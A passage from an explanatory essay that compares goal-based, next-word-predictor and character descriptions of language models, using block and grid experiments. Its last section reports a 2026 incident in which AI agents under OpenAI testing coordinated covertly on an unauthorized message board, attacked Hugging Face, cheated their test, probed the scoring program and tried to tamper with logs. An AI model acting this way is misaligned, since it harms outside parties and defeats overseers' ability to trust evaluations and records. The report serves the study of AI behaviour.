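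| Block its usual way of doing the task | It tries another way | It tries another way if the character would | It repeats the usual steps, unless its training text contains similar obstacles |

Models that write private notes before answering complicate the twenty questions test, because they could write down an object at the start and keep to it.

Some results from the experiments with blocks and grids fit a goal-based description better, and others fit a mechanistic one. GPT-OSS-20B fetched a key when it needed one and played equally well on rotated grids, which fits a goal-based description. Its attraction to a useless key fits the habits of its training text better. Some of the weaker models that Everitt and colleagues tested got stuck repeating the same measurement, which is easier to predict if we treat them as next-word predictors than as systems trying to measure a height accurately.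 Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse, as we would expect if it was playing someone who had stopped caring. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether language models are best understood as agents.

"Next-word predictor" accurately describes what a language model produces, but it gives few predictions by itself, because an observer still has to know which words are likely to come next. For a chatbot working on a task, the quickest way to estimate that is often to ask what somebody trying to complete the task would write. The description then relies on a goal, though it also helps the observer see where the goal-based prediction may fail. The character description also relies on a goal, but the observer looks for it in the instructions and the conversation so far.

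### Two goals for one attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been coordinating on an unauthorized message board.

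The agents might have been trying to steal the answers to their test, or to find out how the program that scored the test worked. Either goal could lead them to break into the same company. METR judged that the second was the main motive.

The order of events supports that judgement. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents had a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Agents that only wanted answers would have had little reason to continue, but agents that didn't yet know what the scoring program would accept would have had to find out. Both goals may have been means to a high score, so the evidence favours one account of what the agents were looking for but doesn't settle what they ultimately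 wanted.
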